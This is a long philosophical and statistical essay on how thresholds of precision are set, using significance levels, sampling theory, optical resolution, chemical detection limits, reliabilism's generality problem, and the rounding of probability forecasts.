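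Suppose researchers test 1,100 treatments, of which 100 work. At a significance level of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 useless treatments will appear to work. If the experiments are large enough to detect 80 of the 100 real effects, 50 of the 130 announced discoveries, or 38 per cent, are false. Lowering the level to 0.005 cuts the false discoveries to about 5, but experiments of the same size detect only about 50 of the real effects. The share of discoveries that are false falls to 9 per cent, while the number of missed effects rises from 20 to 50. The researchers would need about 70 per cent more participants to keep detecting 80. Whether the lower level is better depends on how bad a false discovery is compared with a missed one.

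The proposers also argued that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence when measured by the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are on two hypotheses. Critics answered that the result depends on which rival hypothesis one picks. In the forecast example, a count of exactly 60 is almost ten times as probable at a true frequency of 60 per cent as at 70 per cent, but if the rival is 50 per cent, the ratio is only 1.3. So the Bayes factor does not provide a neutral threshold either.

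One group of critics, Daniël Lakens and colleagues, wanted researchers to justify their own significance level. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the past decade's reforms, describes their argument that the level should depend on the consequences of errors, the prior plausibility of the hypothesis and the sample size. This applies the milk drinker's reasoning to experiments, and it has the drawback Jeffrey pointed out to Rudner, that readers of the same article may have very different things at stake.

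Other critics wanted to drop the threshold. According to *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), Blakeley McShane and colleagues proposed in 2019 that researchers report the p-value as a continuous quantity and weigh it together with prior evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, and costs and benefits. Valentin Amrhein and colleagues wanted to replace statistical significance with confidence intervals, which show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Dropping the threshold is attractive because evidence with a p-value of 0.049 is hardly stronger than evidence with one of 0.051. But a confidence interval needs a level too. A 95 per cent interval usually excludes zero exactly when a two-sided test at 5 per cent rejects "no effect", so a reader who checks only whether the interval contains zero is in effect still using the 5 per cent threshold.

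The dispute over significance thresholds was still going on in 2026. In 2016 the American Statistical Association had warned researchers not to base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. That warning is compatible with a later statement by Yoav Benjamini and others, reported in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, that thresholds may be appropriate when people choose them in context. *Statistical Significance Revisited* is more critical of the call to retire statistical significance, which it says would undermine the foundation of the classical tests and leave decisions to confidence intervals and improvised methods. Even if journals stopped printing the word "significant", a health service would still have to decide whether to buy a drug.

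### Making "no meaningful effect" testable

Experimenters often want to report that a treatment makes no difference. They cannot show that its effect is exactly zero, because any experiment would miss a small enough effect, so they say there is "no meaningful effect". Unless they specify how large an effect would be meaningful, this claim is very hard to contradict. If a herbal tea turns out to lengthen sleep by 20 minutes a night, they can reply that 20 minutes is not meaningful.

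Statisticians deal with this by naming a smallest effect of interest before they collect the data. Suppose the researchers choose 15 minutes. "No meaningful effect" now means that the tea changes average sleep by less than 15 minutes in either direction. To support this claim, they use an equivalence test, in which they try to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least 15 minutes in either direction. If the data fit only effects between 2 and 10 minutes, the tea works but not enough to matter. If they fit only effects between 18 and 30 minutes, the claim is refuted. If they fit anything from a loss of 5 minutes to a gain of 25, the experiment was too small to show whether the claim is true.

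The last case is common, and researchers can miss it when they use an ordinary test. If they fail to reject "no effect", they may report that there is no effect when they have studied too few people to detect one.

Nobody needs the true frequency to be exactly 70 per cent, so the forecaster could use the same method to defend the more reasonable claim that it is within five points of 70. Her count of 60 does not refute this, because if the true frequency were 65 per cent, a count of 60 or lower would have a probability of about 17 per cent. But 100 events are too few to support the claim. Even a count of 70 would not rule out 65 per cent, since at that frequency a count of 70 or higher also has a probability of about 17 per cent. With a count of 700 out of 1,000, the equivalence test would reject both 65 and 75 per cent, even at the stricter level of 0.005.

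Researchers who set a threshold for the effect must still choose a significance level. The effect threshold is easier to discuss because it is in units such as minutes of sleep or percentage points, and people can say how much such a difference matters to them. A shift worker who sleeps four hours a night may care about a difference of 10 minutes, but her reason for setting the threshold there has nothing to do with falsifiability.

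### What stating a line in advance achieves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* quotes Popper's demand that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Without this rule, the forecaster could choose her significance level after the count, picking 0.5 per cent if 60 events occur and something stricter if 55 do, so no count would ever refute her. If she commits herself to 5 per cent beforehand, she takes a risk, because 61 events or fewer will count against her.

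She would also take a risk by committing to 0.5 per cent, or to a round number such as "fewer than 60". Any of these lines would make her forecasts testable in practice, so testability is no reason to think that a particular line is correct. Two forecasters could state different lines, get the same count of 60 and receive opposite verdicts, each right under the rule its forecaster accepted. Neither rule was written to determine which of them is *really* accurate enough.

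Some lines are still better than others. A forecaster might announce that she will admit failure only if none of the 100 events occurs. She has set this line in advance, and a count of zero would refute her, but she would almost certainly pass even if her events happened only a third of the time. A good test must be one that bad forecasts will probably fail. If the true frequency is 60 per cent, the test at 5 per cent detects the error about 62 times in 100, and the test at 0.5 per cent about 30 times. But the test at 5 per cent also wrongly fails accurate forecasts 3.4 times in 100, compared with 0.4 times for the test at 0.5 per cent.

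We can use these figures to rule out absurd thresholds and to compare the errors that the others would lead to. To choose between 61 and 57, we still have to decide how much worse it is to trust bad forecasts than to reject good ones. A farmer who relies on the forecasts to protect a crop and a family planning a picnic could reasonably choose different thresholds.

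## Whether nature settles how fine is fine enough

Nothing about the weather determines how much error in a forecast is too much. Engineers who record sound seem to have a firmer standard. They turn a sound into a list of numbers by measuring it at regular intervals, and a theorem gives the exact rate at which they must measure. If any line between "fine enough" and "too coarse" depends on the world and not on people's needs, this one should.

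### The sampling theorem

A sound is a mixture of pure tones, each with its own frequency, measured in cycles per second (hertz). According to the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, if a sound contains no frequencies above B hertz, more than 2B samples per second are enough to recover it exactly, including its values between the samples.

If B is 5,000 hertz, the sampling rate must be above 10,000 samples per second. An engineer who takes only 8,000 cannot tell a tone of 5,000 hertz from one of 3,000. If both tones start at a peak height of 1, the samples of each are 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1 and so on. They match because the higher tone completes five-eighths of a cycle between samples and the lower one three-eighths, and the wave has the same height at both points. At 12,000 samples per second the engineer can tell them apart, because the second sample is −0.87 for the higher tone and 0 for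 the lower one.

*Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) gives the best-known proof. Shannon's intuitive reason is that the signal cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency, or 1/(2B) seconds. The proof uses the signal's spectrum, a record of how much of each frequency it contains. Since the spectrum is zero above B, Shannon can write it as a sum of simple waves, and he shows that the samples give the sizes of those waves. So the samples determine the spectrum, which determines the signal. To rebuild the signal from samples 1/(2B) seconds apart, an engineer places a pulse shaped like sin(2πBt)/(2πBt) at each sample, where t is the time from that sample, and scales it to the sample's height. Each pulse is zero at all the other samples, so the sum matches every sample.

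A sorites argument fails here because one of its steps is false. At exactly 10,000 samples per second, a 5,000-hertz tone can pass through zero at every sample, so that the engineer records silence. At 10,001 this cannot happen, so the conditional "if 10,001 samples per second are enough, so are 10,000" is false, and anyone can check why. Ferreira and Higgins (2023), in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*, describe how several engineers arrived at the sampling principle almost independently between 1928 and 1949. One of them, H. Raabe, derived the minimum rate and also built equipment that reconstructed signals from samples taken at that rate. People who work separately seldom choose the same convention, so the minimum rate looks like a discovery.

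They discovered the rate for perfect recovery, which is more than most listeners need. Shannon points out that the ear hardly notices certain changes in the timing of a sound's component tones. If it noticed none of them, half as many numbers would be enough to describe speech. The theorem also assumes that the signal has a highest frequency.

### Whether real signals have a highest frequency

Slepian's *On Bandwidth* (1976) presents this assumption as a dilemma. A pair of copper wires cannot carry light, so a signal that arrives over them surely has no frequencies above some enormous limit, such as 10²⁰ hertz. But a signal with any such limit is mathematically so smooth that any piece of it, however short, determines the rest. It cannot be silent for even a second unless it is always silent, so it never starts or stops, but real signals do both. Shannon had already admitted that no signal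 can keep strictly within both a band of frequencies and a stretch of time, and settled for one that is "very small" outside the stretch.

Slepian concludes that it is "a nonsense question" whether real signals have a highest frequency. A highest frequency is a feature of the mathematical model, where it depends on the signal's values in the infinitely remote past and future. No measurement could show that a voltage was exactly zero at every moment before noon. His position is close to Bridgman's view that a question is meaningless if no operation could answer it, but Slepian also requires that a model's measurable results hardly change when someone alters a detail that nobody could measure. He remarks that few people would board a plane if its designers' model predicted stable flight for an irrational value of some parameter and disaster for a nearby rational one.

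He therefore replaces the strict limit with a tolerance, ε, the smallest energy that the instruments can detect. A signal is band-limited to W "at level ε" if its energy above W is less than ε. Suppose that the energy above a given frequency falls tenfold with every extra 1,000 hertz, and that 0.01 units lie above 4,000 hertz.

| Smallest energy that matters | Highest frequency that matters | Samples needed per second |
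|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,000 hertz | 8,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 hertz | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,000 hertz | 12,000 |

The signal is the same in every row. The factor of 2 comes from mathematics, but the frequency to be doubled depends on the smallest energy the engineer cares about. That frequency also depends on the volume. Doubling the signal's strength quadruples its energy, which raises the figure in the top row from 4,000 hertz to about 4,600.

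Slepian proves a version of the sampling principle that allows for this. A signal of bandwidth W that lasts T seconds takes roughly 2WT numbers to describe, and the relative error in this estimate shrinks as W or T grows. He stresses that this holds however well people can measure energy, provided that the error they allow in the description is slightly larger than ε. He is right about the formula, but the W and T of any particular signal depend on ε, so better instruments can change the number of samples it needs.

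His definition also leads to something like the tolerance principle. He counts two signals as "really indistinguishable" if the difference between them has less energy than ε, and notes that one signal can be indistinguishable from a second, and the second from a third, even when the first and third are distinguishable. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an engineer makes a series of recordings, each slightly quieter than the last, so that the difference between neighbours has an energy of 0.008. Recordings two steps apart differ by twice as much in strength and so by four times as much in energy, 0.032, which the instruments can detect. Anyone who treated indistinguishable recordings as the same signal could conclude, step by step, that a shout is the same signal as silence. Here, though, the mistake is easy to find, because two recordings that are each indistinguishable from a third may still be distinguishable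 from each other.

### Telling two stars apart

Optics has a formula for fineness too. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so a telescope turns a star into a small bright disc with faint rings around it. If two equally bright stars are close together, their discs overlap. In 1879 the English physicist Lord Rayleigh proposed that the stars are just resolved when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other. For a round opening, this happens at an angle of 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the opening. For a telescope 100 millimetres wide and green light of 550 nanometres, the angle is 1.38 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree).

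At that separation, the point midway between the stars is about a quarter dimmer than the peaks. Nothing about light makes a quarter special, and Rayleigh did not claim that it did. He described his rule as "convenient on account of its simplicity", and thought it accurate enough in view of "the necessary uncertainty as to what exactly is meant by resolution". This is definitional uncertainty, like the uncertainty in the diameter of the metal disc.

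In 1916 the American physicist Carroll Sparrow set the limit at the separation where the dip between the stars disappears and the combined image has a flat top. This separation is about 0.95λ/D, or 1.07 arcseconds for the same telescope. Two stars 1.2 arcseconds apart are therefore resolved by Sparrow's criterion but not by Rayleigh's.

Sparrow's line looks less arbitrary because having a dip differs in kind from having none, but it doesn't mark where two stars become indistinguishable from one. Just above his limit, the dip is too faint for anyone to see, and just below it, the image is still longer than it is wide. An astronomer who knows exactly what a single star looks like through her telescope can infer from that shape that there are two. The smallest separation she can detect depends on how much light she collects and how often she is prepared to be wrong. Slepian argues that a sound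 model rules out resolution "far beyond the Rayleigh limit", but "far" is vague, and Sparrow's limit is not far beyond Rayleigh's.

Physics settles much of the question for this telescope. It fixes λ/D, which puts the resolution threshold near one second of arc rather than one minute, but people choose the number that multiplies λ/D. In sampling, mathematics fixes the multiplier, and people choose the tolerance that determines the frequency it multiplies.

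### When a trace counts as detected

Chemists choose their multiplier openly. An instrument that measures lead in water gives slightly different readings each time, even for water with no lead in it. Suppose that once the background is subtracted, the readings follow a bell curve centred on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1 microgram per litre. How much lead can the instrument detect?

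The American chemist Lloyd Currie, who complained in 1968 that the literature contained inconsistent definitions of a detection limit, split this into two questions. The first is how high a reading must be before the chemist reports lead. If she accepts a false alarm for 5 per cent of lead-free samples, the answer is 1.645 micrograms per litre. The second is how much lead a sample must contain for her to be likely to report it. She would miss half the samples that contain exactly 1.645 micrograms per litre, because half their readings would fall below that level. She would miss only 5 per cent of samples that contain twice as much, 3.29 micrograms per litre, and Currie called this amount the detection limit.

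If she allows only 1 per cent of each error, she reports lead when the reading is above 2.33 micrograms per litre, and the detection limit rises to 4.65. Water with 4 micrograms per litre is therefore above the detection limit if she allows 5 per cent of each error, but below it if she allows 1 per cent. Currie added a third, higher level for stating *how much* lead there is. If the scatter may be no more than a tenth of the amount, that level is 10 micrograms per litre. The instrument's noise is a physical fact, but people choose the error rates, just as they choose significance levels.

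### Reliable in which cases

So far the scale has been clear and only the threshold has been in doubt. With reliability, a case's position on the scale can also be in doubt. Suppose a hospital trusts a doctor's diagnoses if she is right at least 85 per cent of the time. She has diagnosed 1,300 rashes, of which 1,000 were common and 300 rare. She was right 90 per cent of the time overall, with 99 per cent on the common rashes and 60 per cent on the rare ones. Suppose also that her only mistakes were taking common rashes for rare ones and rare ones for common ones.

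| Class of cases | Number | Right | Share right | At least 85 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rashes | 1,300 | 1,170 | 90 per cent | yes |
| Common rashes | 1,000 | 990 | 99 per cent | yes |
| Rare rashes | 300 | 180 | 60 per cent | no |
| Rare rashes on the hands | 100 | 95 | 95 per cent | yes |
| Rashes she called common | 1,110 | 990 | 89 per cent | yes |
| Rashes she called rare | 190 | 180 | 95 per cent | yes |

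Suppose a man sees a doctor about a rare rash on his hand. Her accuracy meets the threshold for rashes in general, falls below it for rare rashes, and meets it again for rare rashes on the hands. Vagueness does not explain these conflicting results, because the threshold and all the accuracy figures are exact. Ignoring the broad classes would not help the man, because he does not know that his rash is rare until somebody has diagnosed it correctly. He does know which diagnosis the doctor gave, but when her accuracy is measured separately for each diagnosis she gives, it meets the threshold for all of them.

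Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It clearly affects accounts that define probability as a frequency, since the frequency depends on which cases one counts. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that rival accounts face it too. He distinguished two questions: what the probability is, and which probability should guide a person. He answered the first by saying that every probability is relative to a condition. There is one probability that the diagnosis is right given a rare rash, and another given a rare rash on the hand, but no further probability that is simply the man's own. The practical question of which one to act on remains.

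### The generality problem

The same difficulty threatens reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a repeatable *type* of process can have a rate of success. Those events belong to countless types, including forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). The success rates of these types differ widely, so reliabilism doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified until reliabilists specify which type counts.

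A reliabilist might reply that "justified" is vague, so nobody should expect a precise rule. Conee and Feldman accept that the rule may be vague, but they require it to select a type wherever there is a definite fact about justification, as in Smith's case. The rule must also be principled, rather than a series of choices made case by case to get the right answers, and it must give plausible results. Finally, it must not covertly rely on some other theory, for example by recognising only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

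A type can be too broad or too narrow. If Smith glances at a tree and the type is as broad as "perception", her belief that there is a tree gets the same score as her belief about exactly how many leaves it has. If the type is so narrow that it contains only one case, its success rate is 100 per cent or zero, and a belief is justified whenever it is true.

William Alston, a reliabilist, tried to find a middle way by including only the features that caused the belief. Conee and Feldman answer with the example of Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and declares that the tree is an elm. If only elm leaves have notches like these, a process that starts from them and ends in the belief "that is an elm" is never wrong, so it is as reliable as the judgement of an expert who sees the same notches and knows that they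 indicate an elm.

### Homogeneous classes

One way to single out a class is to require that dividing it further doesn't change the success rate. The class of all rashes fails this requirement because the rate differs between common and rare rashes. The class of rare rashes also fails, because the rate differs between those on the hands and those elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James Beebe starts with the broadest class of beliefs produced by the same information-processing procedure. He then takes the broadest subclass that contains the belief in question and has no statistically relevant subdivisions.

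Dutant and Olsson argue in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that this proposal either does not always select a single type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The second result can arise if we divide the doctor's diagnoses into right and wrong ones. No other division makes a bigger difference to the success rate, and if this one is allowed, the only homogeneous classes have success rates of 100 per cent and zero. To forbid it, a reliabilist needs a rule about which divisions count, and several such rules may look equally reasonable.

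The proposal also needs a tolerance, because in any real record almost every way of dividing the cases shows some difference in accuracy. If the doctor was right about 99.1 per cent of common rashes on Mondays and 98.9 per cent on other days, the hospital will want to put this down to chance, and it has to decide how large a difference it will ignore. Using the true long-run rates instead of the recorded ones would not remove the need for a tolerance. Without one, a true difference of a thousandth of a per cent would split the class, and a patient would have no reason to care about a difference that small.

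Jack Lyons also relies on psychology but allows for conditions that affect the process in a lawful way, such as lighting. Smith's type then becomes something like recognising objects from a certain retinal pattern, in certain light, with a certain distribution of attention. This excludes irrelevant features such as the colour of her socks. But light varies continuously, so unless every tiny change makes a new type, he too needs to say how much the lighting must differ to make one.

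### The categories people converge on

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, looks to ordinary thought for the right level of detail. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people prefer to name things at a middle level, calling an animal a dog rather than a mammal or a labrador. In one of their studies, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word for an object. Rosch's explanation is that people want categories that are few but still informative. Learning that something is furniture tells a person little about it. Learning that it is a chair tells her that it has a seat and can hold her weight, and learning that it is a kitchen chair adds almost nothing.

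Olsson thinks people sort ways of forming beliefs in the same way. "Perceiving" is too broad to be informative, while "seeing" suggests that the object is near, that nothing blocks the view and that the belief is probably right. He therefore predicts that people will say Smith *saw* the tree and judge her reliable on that basis. He reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that people will disagree about reliability unless someone has mentioned a type to them. To decide between the predictions, he suggests showing people about twenty filmed episodes of someone forming a belief. One group would judge whether the belief was justified and another whether it was formed reliably, so that neither judgement could influence the other.

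Martin Jönsson ran experiments along these lines. He showed people film clips of characters who reached various conclusions and asked how each character had done so, without supplying words that might suggest an answer. People converged on the same verbs. *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) describes two of these naming experiments. It also describes a third experiment, in which people's estimates of the reliability of these processes correlated very strongly with their judgements about whether the characters' beliefs were justified and counted as knowledge.

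These results count against the prediction that Olsson attributes to Conee and Feldman, but they give weaker support to his own explanation. Rosch's rule for finding the middle level uses a hierarchy of categories, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and the features people associate with each. In *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, Jönsson (2015) found that the verbs do not form a neat hierarchy of this kind and that people do not associate them with large sets of features. He therefore regards Olsson's proposal as only partly confirmed. The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. People may judge a belief justified because they think the process reliable, or they may call a process reliable because its results strike them as justified.

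Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, raised a different objection in correspondence with Olsson. John sees someone across the room and believes that it is Susan. "Seeing" is reliable. But something partly blocks his view, and "seeing with a blocked view" is unreliable. It blocks only her body, not her face, and "seeing with an insignificantly blocked view" is reliable again. The answer changes with each refinement, as it did for the rash on the man's hand, and a shared preference for the word "seeing" does not show that the refining should stop there.

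How serious this is depends on what the shared categories are for. Olsson wants to show that reliabilism fits the everyday concept of justification, so how people ordinarily sort processes matters a great deal to him. A patient, however, wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis. If everyone who watched a film of his appointment said that the doctor "looked at the rash", they would agree on a class in which she is right 90 per cent of the time, but their agreement would not make her more accurate about rare rashes.

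### When the choice of class makes no difference

Goldman has also suggested that reliabilists can often do without a single correct type. In his example, Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots using roughly the same technique. Her friend Henry can see that her method is reliable, although he could not describe it in detail. Olsson explains the underlying logic in a footnote: it would be enough to find, for each belief, a set of types that are either all reliable or all unreliable. This applies the supervaluationist's idea to classes instead of cut-offs, and it gives a definite answer for many of the doctor's patients. If a woman has a common rash, for example, the doctor passes for every class in the table that includes her.

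*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the reference class problem becomes less severe when people make predictions about many individuals at once, and that purely statistical methods can then keep it small, although they cannot solve it for one individual. A hospital planning for the next 1,300 rashes can use the figures for several classes together without deciding which one truly measures the doctor's reliability. The man with the rare rash on his hand has only one diagnosis to accept or reject, and the classes give different figures for his case. Even an exact threshold of 85 per cent therefore does not determine whether his doctor is reliable enough.

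## What rounding forecasts shows about useful precision

Experts often give their judgements as probabilities, which raises the question of how precise those probabilities need to be. An intelligence analyst can say that a government will probably fall, or give the chance as 70 per cent, or as 72 per cent. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, doubted that the difference between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance reflects anything more than how strongly the analyst is convinced. His doubt resembles the tolerance principle, but we can test it because forecasts have outcomes. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) did so in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding a very large number of forecasts and checking whether they became less accurate.

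### The rounding test

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly chose who worked in teams and who received an hour's training in probability. Each year it named the top 2 per cent of performers "superforecasters".

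Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance and it happens, her error is 0.4 and her score is 0.4², or 0.16. If it doesn't happen, her score is 0.6², or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With two bins, 60 per cent becomes 75, and with three it becomes 50. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which imply only that something is likely. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. US intelligence guidelines use seven categories, from "remote" to "almost certain".

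Rounding forecasts can make their scores better or worse. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 60 per cent chance and another 100 a 70 per cent chance. If 60 of the first group and 70 of the second happen, her average score is 0.225 (lower is better), and replacing all 200 forecasts with 65 per cent worsens it to 0.2275. But if 65 events in each group happen, the same rounding improves her score from 0.23 to 0.2275. In that case her distinction between 60 and 70 per cent was worthless, as Lowenthal suspected.

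### What rounding cost

The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened each group's Brier scores.

| Group | Brier score before rounding | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 48.6 |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4 | 236.1 | 562.0 |

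Even untrained people working alone lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into two or three bins. If Lowenthal meant that forecasters could do no better than a few broad categories, he was wrong about these forecasters.

The superforecasters' 562 per cent loss with two bins overstates how much worse their forecasts became. The figure is an average of the percentage changes on individual questions, and those changes are enormous when the original score was close to zero. If someone gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, rounding her forecast to 25 per cent raises her score from 0.0004 to 0.0625, or by more than 15,000 per cent. The superforecasters' average score of 0.093 can't have risen by 562 per cent, because it would then be above 0.6, and the worst possible score with forecasts of 25 and 75 per cent is 0.5625. Their median loss with two bins was 142 per cent,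 still far above the median of 22 per cent for all forecasters.

Not all the precision was useful. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts, those within about 14 points of 0 or 100 per cent, improved the median score slightly, by 0.5 per cent. Many forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding 1 per cent up to 7 reduced the penalty when they were wrong. The improvement was 7.5 per cent under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened and which penalises confident mistakes severely. However, rounding extreme forecasts made superforecasters less accurate under both scores.

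### The number of bins a forecaster can use

Friedman and colleagues defined a threshold, B\*, to find where extra precision stops helping. B\* is the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding is not statistically greater than zero, in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. For the 375 questions with enough data, B\* averaged 6.1 and exceeded seven for 42 per cent. The researchers also calculated B\* for each person, and it averaged 11.3 for superforecasters.

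These two averages are not directly comparable, because one is taken over questions and the other over people. A question has only one outcome, so if rounding happens to move most forecasts towards it, their scores will improve however skilful the forecasters were. A better comparison for the 11.3 is the figure of about 3.6 bins that a regression predicts as the B\* of a man of average age and accuracy who was never a superforecaster.

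B\* depends on ability. People with better Brier scores had a higher B\*, and training and teamwork each added roughly half a bin. Since the project assigned both at random, they probably caused the increase. Education, numeracy and tests of reasoning style predicted almost nothing about B\* after controlling for accuracy.

But B\* also rose by about one bin for each standard deviation increase in the number of questions a person answered. Practice may have made people better at fine distinctions. A small loss is also easier to detect in a larger number of forecasts, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

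### How more forecasts raise B\* without more skill

A forecaster's B\* can rise even if her ability never changes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that a forecast's expected Brier penalty is the square of its distance from the true probability. A forecast that is 10 points off therefore has an expected penalty of only 0.01, which luck can easily hide. If the true probability is always 50 per cent, someone who always says 60 has a 16 per cent chance of beating someone who always says 50 over 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance over 400.

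Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Rounding each one to the midpoint of one of B equal bins raises her expected Brier score, where lower is better, by the average squared movement, 1/(12B²). Her expected score before rounding is 1/6, so the proportional loss is 1/(2B²). That is 12.5 per cent with two bins, 5.6 per cent with three and 1.0 per cent with seven. The loss shrinks as bins are added but never reaches zero.

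A test can detect the loss only if she makes enough forecasts. MacKay also shows that if the root mean square difference between two sets of forecasts is δ, the gap between their average scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. With seven bins, δ is about 0.041 and the expected loss is about 0.0017. Over 400 questions, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.0021, enough to hide the loss. Over 6,400 questions, it is at most 0.0005, which is small enough for the loss to be clear.

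At the 5 per cent level, a one-sided test detects a loss more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero; at the 0.5 per cent level, the loss must be more than 2.576 standard deviations above zero. The results below assume that her losses equal their expected values and that the standard deviation is at its maximum.

| Questions answered | B\* at 5 per cent | B\* at 0.5 per cent | Loss from seven bins |
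|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 per cent |
| 400 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 per cent |
| 1,600 | 8 | 5 | 1.0 per cent |
| 6,400 | 15 | 9 | 1.0 per cent |

Her ability and what she loses by rounding are the same in every row. The test that Friedman and colleagues used compares medians instead of averages, so its exact values would differ, but it also becomes more sensitive with more data. The result also depends on the significance level, which scientists dispute for other reasons. With 6,400 questions, she can "use" 15 bins at one level and only 9 at another.

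### What kind of fact B\* is

B\* is an operational threshold because anyone with the same forecasts, scoring rule and significance level will calculate the same value, apart from small chance differences when a forecast falls on the edge of a bin. But it does not mark a point at which precision stops carrying information, since "not statistically greater than zero" means only that the test did not detect a loss.

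The test's use of medians can also make useless precision look useful. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 2 per cent chance, and seven of them happen. Rounding the forecasts to 7 per cent makes 93 scores slightly worse and seven much better, so the average score improves. A test based on medians would still show a loss, because most of the scores got worse.

The position of the bins matters too. A forecaster who only ever says 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent loses nothing with five equal bins, because those values are the midpoints. With ten equal bins, the same values fall on the edges, and rounding moves each forecast by 5 points. This matters in practice because 49 per cent of the tournament forecasts were multiples of ten. US intelligence guidelines have used both equal and unequal sets of seven categories. Across all forecasters, the average loss in accuracy was 1.9 per cent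 with the equal set and 0.7 per cent with the unequal set. Only the smaller loss was statistically significant, because the larger one varied more from question to question.

B\* depends on a more stable fact, which is how much accuracy a person can expect to lose at each level of coarseness, on a given kind of question and under a given scoring rule. More forecasts improve our estimates of those losses but don't change the losses themselves. To get a threshold from them, we have to say how large a loss matters, just as an experimenter has to name a smallest effect of interest. If the perfectly accurate forecaster will tolerate a loss of 5 per cent, she needs only four bins, and if she will tolerate only 1 per cent, she needs eight, however many questions she answers.

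How much loss from rounding is tolerable depends on how people use the forecasts. The man drinks his milk only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of being good. Rounding to seven equal bins would turn a forecast of 87 per cent into 93, and he would drink milk that falls short of his threshold. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent would drink it on either forecast.

### Forecasters whose precision does harm

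The tournament's results do not show that people in general should give finer probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that various statements, mostly about current affairs, were true. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so on average they would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything.

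The officials had relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Answering 50 per cent to everything is the same as rounding into a single bin, so a rounding test applied to their average score would suggest that they could not use even two categories. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making people more cautious. The result of a rounding test therefore depends on both what people know and how well they turn it into numbers, and a short warning can improve the numbers without adding to people's knowledge.

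### Adding noise instead of rounding

In online discussions, forecasters later proposed adding random noise to forecasts instead of rounding them. The method converts each probability p into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), adds a random amount, converts the result back into a probability and calculates the logarithmic score. Averaging the score over many repetitions shows how much the noise reduces accuracy. The more precise the forecasts, the less noise it should take to lower the score by a chosen amount.

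The log-odds scale has an advantage near 0 and 100 per cent. Ordinary bins may group 96 and 99.9 per cent together, although the odds are 24 to 1 and 999 to 1. Noise that doubles or halves the odds changes 50 per cent to 67 or 33, but changes 99 per cent only to 99.5 or 98. Adding noise also avoids the problem of forecasts that fall on the edge of a bin.

However, the method has a serious flaw when combined with the logarithmic score, because the average fall in the score does not depend on whether the event happened. Take a forecast of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, and suppose the noise is equally likely to double or halve the odds. The forecast becomes 89 or 67 per cent. The average logarithmic score falls from −0.223 to −0.262 if the event happens, and from −1.609 to −1.648 if it does not, a fall of 0.038 in both cases. The two falls are equal for any forecast and any noise that averages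 zero on the log-odds scale, because the scores for the two outcomes differ by exactly the log-odds, and such noise leaves the average log-odds unchanged.

The method cannot distinguish a brilliant forecaster from one who gave the same probabilities at random. It mainly measures how close people's forecasts are to 50 per cent. The same noise worsens the score of a 50 per cent forecast by 0.059, so someone who gave that answer to every question would count as more precise than someone who always correctly said 80 per cent. With the Brier score the outcomes do matter, but we would still have to choose how large a fall in accuracy is too much.

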